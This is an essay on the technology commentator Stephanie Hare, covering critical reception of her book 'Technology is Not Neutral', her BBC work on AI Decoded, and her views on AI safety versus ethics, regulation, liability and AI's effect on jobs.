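The idea in the title is older than the book. The historian Melvin Kranzberg said in the 1980s that there are no neutral tools, according to the philosopher Tom Chatfield in an interview with Cal Flyn for the website Five Books. Hare's contribution was a short introduction for people who would not read the academic literature, and readers have mostly judged it as one.

Her biographies make two claims for the book's success. The Financial Times claim is reasonably well supported, since London Publishing Partnership quotes John Thornhill's entry on the book from the newspaper's "Best Summer books of 2022" list for technology. *Stephanie Hare's "Technology is Not Neutral" reviewed in the FT* (Clark, 2024) presents a second Financial Times tribute as a review, but it was a reader's recommendation. The claim that the book is on the syllabus at Harvard Law School is weaker, because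 it rests on biographies such as the Law Society of Scotland's, which names no course, teacher or year. There is firmer evidence of more modest use, as members of the Data Ethics and Society Reading Group (2024) voted to read the book for their March meeting.

Taylor, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, is its most useful independent critic. She found it a pleasure to read and thought the chapter on the six branches was the most useful part, especially for undergraduates and newcomers. But she thought that Hare, in keeping the style easy, engaged too little with earlier scholarship. Hare separates forks and wheels from information technology, saying they do not alter the experience of being human in the same way. This distinction makes her thesis narrower than her title. Taylor objects that wheels have shaped people's sense of time and culture, and that early computers needed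 them. Her example, the Enigma machine, was a cipher device rather than a computer, but she is right that the boundary is hard to maintain.

Taylor's criticisms of the book's politics matter more. She thought its outlook was very Western, with China appearing mainly as a threat, and that its framework for asking who draws the line overlooks that powerful people already draw it. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Hare does ask about power in the facial recognition chapter, but a list of questions doesn't enable an Uber driver to make the company answer them.

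Taylor also wanted guidance on "ethics washing", in which companies advertise principles they do not follow. Hare told Oversharing that ethics could help a company make money, and cited the many iPhone users who refused tracking once Apple gave them a clear choice. If customers will pay for ethics, companies also have a reason to fake it, and customers need some way to tell whether a company follows the principles it advertises.

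## Broadcasting and public views on AI

Hare was a regular voice on BBC radio well before her book came out. Two training schemes, which she lists without dates on her website, helped to prepare her. One was BBC Expert Women, which the BBC's training academy ran to put more women experts on air. Kate Devlin, a computing lecturer, was one of 60 people chosen from more than 2,000 applicants. *‘Our Correspondent’, Dr Kate Devlin* describes her day there as four short sessions, with a studio discussion. Hare had won a place by May 2019, when The Data Lab's *Stephanie Hare, Researcher and Broadcaster* (2019) introduced her as a BBC expert with a regular column on business radio.

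The Foreign Policy Interrupted fellowship offered similar training. According to HKDepo's *The FPI Fellowship Program*, fellows took six weekly hour-long online classes on how the media work and how to build a personal brand, then worked with an editor or producer at a major news outlet. The organisers were planning only their fourth round for early 2017, so Hare probably held the fellowship within a few years of going independent in 2018.

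By then she had appeared on the World Service as a historian, in the 2017 programme about Papon. In October 2018 the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs noted that she had recently written for the BBC about biometrics and automated decisions. She later appeared monthly on the World Service programme *Business Matters*, according to her undated biography for Smart City Expo, an urban technology conference. The biography also mentions her television work on AI, so it describes a later stage of her career.

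Hare's television work was on *AI: Decoded*, which looks at the week's AI news. It began as part of *The Context*, a BBC news programme. An undated biography from the software company Finastra calls Hare its "regular guest expert". TheTVDB's *AI Decoded* page lists it as a separate series from 27 April 2025, with a first episode on whether AI can really understand language.

It is unclear when Hare became a co-presenter. On 7 June 2025, another presenter ran the discussion on BBC News' *AI Decoded* (2025) and introduced her as "our regular ai decoded contributor". When she appeared on the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Global Issues Accelerated by AI (with Solutions)* on 28 October, her biography said that she co-presented the programme. Either the BBC had promoted her in between, or whoever wrote the biography used the grander title for someone who filed reports and sat on the panel.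 The series returned in January 2026, and one online catalogue's *AI Decoded* page shows 38 episodes up to 1 August. The booking agents London Speaker Bureau and JLA advertise her as co-presenter, so she probably still had that role in 2026, but their pages are undated.

### The commentator's job

The June 2025 episode, on AI in schools, is a fair example of her work on the programme. Hare filmed a report at an education trade fair in London, where she talked to an avatar of Shakespeare made by the company 2wai and took a virtual tour of an Arctic research station. The film was cheerful and close to a product demonstration, and it included the avatar praising the programme.

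She was tougher in the studio, where two people from 2wai were on the panel. She asked about the funding model, since Britain was closing libraries and teachers were buying school supplies out of their own salaries. She said the avatar felt like "a ferrari when what kids need are basics". Gary Shoefield of 2wai agreed it was a Ferrari, but said schools could afford it and the avatars spoke 80 languages. Hare replied that wealthy families had always been able to buy tutors, and that she was all for the tool if it could give any child the same boost without replacing classroom teaching.

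2wai's evidence was mostly about how engaged the children were. Another guest, the digital education adviser Mairead Pratschke, cited stronger evidence from a Harvard physics course, where a purpose-built chatbot had raised learning outcomes as well as engagement. She said this was because the chatbot was designed around the way the teacher taught, which is a reason not to assume that a talking Shakespeare would have the same effect.

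Hare explained how she sees her job in a November 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American ethics non-profit. When a company launches a new technology, she said, investors get excited, journalists looking for clicks exaggerate what it can do, other companies fear being left behind, and people worry about their jobs, so sober information gets lost. In August 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that large language models were in effect still test versions, with flaws that were hard to spot, and Hare thought this warning belonged on every front page. She tries to get such information to people in a form that is "digestible, clear, actionable".

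She also complained that commentators face no consequences for being confident and wrong. She argued that someone who is always first and right half the time keeps an audience, while a slower analyst with a better record loses out. She offered no data, but the claim is plausible because hardly anyone tracks how often pundits are right. Hare refused to predict where AI was going because, she said, neither she nor her interviewer would have foreseen in October 2022 what the following year would bring. She did say flatly that Britain would pass no AI legislation, and Rishi Sunak's government left office in July 2024 without a general AI law. In 2025 she volunteered that her book covers AI only cursorily and leaves out the climate.

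Hare decides what matters by asking people outside the industry. She told SuperDataScience that her friends don't care about deals between chip companies, and that she would rather find out what people on the street in Hackney, in east London, want to know. They ask what their children should study and how to stay employed. She has also deleted her X account and now travels more to see things for herself, although this makes her research slower and more expensive. Her method is a good corrective to industry gossip, but it is less useful for finding dangers that the public hasn't heard of yet.

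Hare told the Carnegie Council that, besides broadcasting, she assesses technologies for private clients, including investors who want due diligence before they put money in. Agents also offer her as a keynote speaker, and London Speaker Bureau advertises talks including "The AI Pendulum" and "The truth about AI and work". In the same Carnegie interview, she warned that people with a financial stake in AI were fighting to make their own narratives win. There is no sign that her clients have influenced what she says on air, but she did not name them, so viewers cannot check. She said in 2025 that she had no product to sell, meaning things like a podcast or newsletter, but she does sell talks and advice.

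### Existential risk for whom?

In the Carnegie interview, held shortly after the British government's AI safety summit, Arthur Holland Michel asked Hare whether AI safety was displacing AI ethics. Roughly, people who talk about safety tend to worry about losing control of very capable systems, while those who talk about ethics worry about harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Hare called the distinction "inside baseball" and said that people in a coffee shop would shrug at it and then ask about their jobs.

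Hare asked whether "safety" covered harms such as pornographic deepfakes made from schoolgirls' photographs, or only threats on the scale of nuclear war. The girls and their parents had no protection, and the police did not know whether a crime had taken place. "Existential risk for whom?" she asked. She did not say whether she thought AI could wipe out humanity.

People who put extreme risks first answer that everyone is at risk, including the schoolgirls. This isn't only a fringe view. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) notes that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that today's systems are at least 100,000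 times too dangerous to allow. That figure depends on a probability of disaster that nobody can measure, but he would still have a case if it were a thousand times too high. In October 2025 he and some 800 others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely.

Public indifference to a danger is also weak evidence of how large it is. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how people had stopped discussing extinction and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Its guest, Nate Soares, was still discussing extinction, and the public's loss of interest gave him no reason to stop.

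Hare has made much the same argument about pandemics. In her 2023 interview with Mike and Jas Breslin, she recalled that experts had warned of a pandemic, but most governments had classed it as low probability and high impact even though it was only a matter of time. She said the problem that kept her up at night was one she knew must be out there but did not know how to find.

Her question is still worth putting to governments. A minister can hold a summit on future catastrophe and do nothing about the deepfakes, and the word "safety" makes that gap easier to miss. But the distinction she dismisses affects which remedy a government should choose. A girl whose picture someone has abused needs a law that makes the abuse a crime and a person she can sue. Neither would help after a catastrophe, so anyone who takes that risk seriously will want checks before a system is built or released.

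### Guardrails and the right to sue

Hare distrusts the word "guardrails". In 2023 she heard it mostly from people who did not want new regulation, and she advised asking them what they meant. If the answer was principles, guidelines or an ethics committee, she said, "it does not work". She compared such measures to an umbrella in a hurricane, which is better than nothing but will not keep you dry. Her test was whether the measure would let her sue someone or hold them liable.

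A defender of voluntary standards can reply that engineers can revise a standard in months, while a statute takes years and may be out of date by the time it passes. Standards can also acquire legal force, since a court deciding whether a company was careless may look at what careful companies do. A right to sue also does little for someone who cannot afford a lawyer or find the anonymous person who made the deepfake.

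In the schools episode of *AI Decoded*, Shoefield said that BT, the telecoms company bringing the Shakespeare avatar to English schools, had set the protections it wanted, including letting teachers see what children asked. He said 2wai met them all before BT took the product to market. He did not mention any statute. BT was a large customer that could turn the product down, and that was apparently enough to secure the protections.

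If it worked, it was because BT had something 2wai wanted. The person Hare has in mind, a parent whose child came to harm, would not have that leverage, so her test does identify something voluntary schemes lack. Taken literally, though, the test is too narrow, because a regulator that can fine a company or withdraw its product also constrains the company, even if no victim can sue. Hare seems to accept this, since elsewhere in the interview she asks for regulators who are able to regulate. The EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation when she spoke, came into force in August 2024 and provides for heavy fines, but it gives injured people no new right to damages.

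### Forks, oaths and power stations

By October 2025 Hare sounded more relaxed about regulation. She told SuperDataScience that the law should address harmful uses of tools rather than the tools themselves. A fork can be used to feed someone or stab them, so the law forbids stabbing but does not regulate forks. She wanted as few rules as possible, all of them clear and easy to enforce.

This fits her earlier call to forbid some uses of facial recognition. It fits less well with the title of her book, because people who think technology is neutral also say that the law should punish the stabber. It also doesn't quite fit the safety standards for aircraft, baby seats and medicines that she praised in the same answer, which apply to products before anyone has misused them. The host, Jon Krohn, pointed out that Britain regulates knives, and she said she thought about that a lot. A rule about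 uses is enough when the harm is easy to see and the culprit is easy to find. But passengers can't inspect an aircraft, so somebody has to do it beforehand, and much AI software is similar in this respect.

She also likes the idea of a Hippocratic oath for technologists, "precisely because it isn't enforceable". Two years earlier she had dismissed principles and guidelines because nobody could enforce them. The two positions are compatible if the oath forms people's character and the law deals with what they do, which seems to be her view. But she supported the oath by pointing to the ethical codes of lawyers, accountants and British civil servants, and those professions can discipline members who break them. Her historical example also involves enforcement. Doctors revised their oath after the Second World War because some of their colleagues had taken part in Nazi murder, and a court at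 Nuremberg held those colleagues to account.

Her priorities have changed more than her principles. In 2023 she mentioned in passing that analysts often neglect technology's effect on the climate. In 2025, when Krohn asked her to choose the most urgent frontier technology, she named the climate crisis and biodiversity loss instead. She also doubted that Britain could build the data centres its government had promised, because the electricity grid was "not fit for purpose", power prices were by her account the highest in Europe, and the country had just had four heatwaves and too little rain. She proposed checking in five to ten years how many had been built, the kind of follow-up she had said commentators never face.

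### Working in lockstep

Hare told the Breslins in 2023 that she did not think it was "ever going to be a case of replacing humans", though she joked that robot overlords might correct her in 2050. She expected people and technology to work "in lockstep". She said librarians would still have jobs, though their work would change, because a good archivist remembers the untagged box that might be worth opening and a machine can't.

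Hare avoids predictions, so "ever" was a bold word for her to use. By late 2026 AI agents were often completing software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is indirect evidence, because it shows what the software can do and not how many programmers have lost their jobs. It also doesn't cover librarians, who may well be safer because they work with material that nobody has digitised, such as the untagged box.

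Some people can work in lockstep with AI while others are replaced by it. If one archivist with good software can do the work of three, that archivist is working with AI as Hare imagined, but the other two have lost their jobs.

By October 2025, Hare had come closer to this worry, though she did not take back what she had told the librarians. She said people were asking her how to stay relevant now that employers were telling them to use AI or lose their jobs. She was scornful of the word "exited", which she said Accenture, her former employer, used for what happened to those who did not use it.
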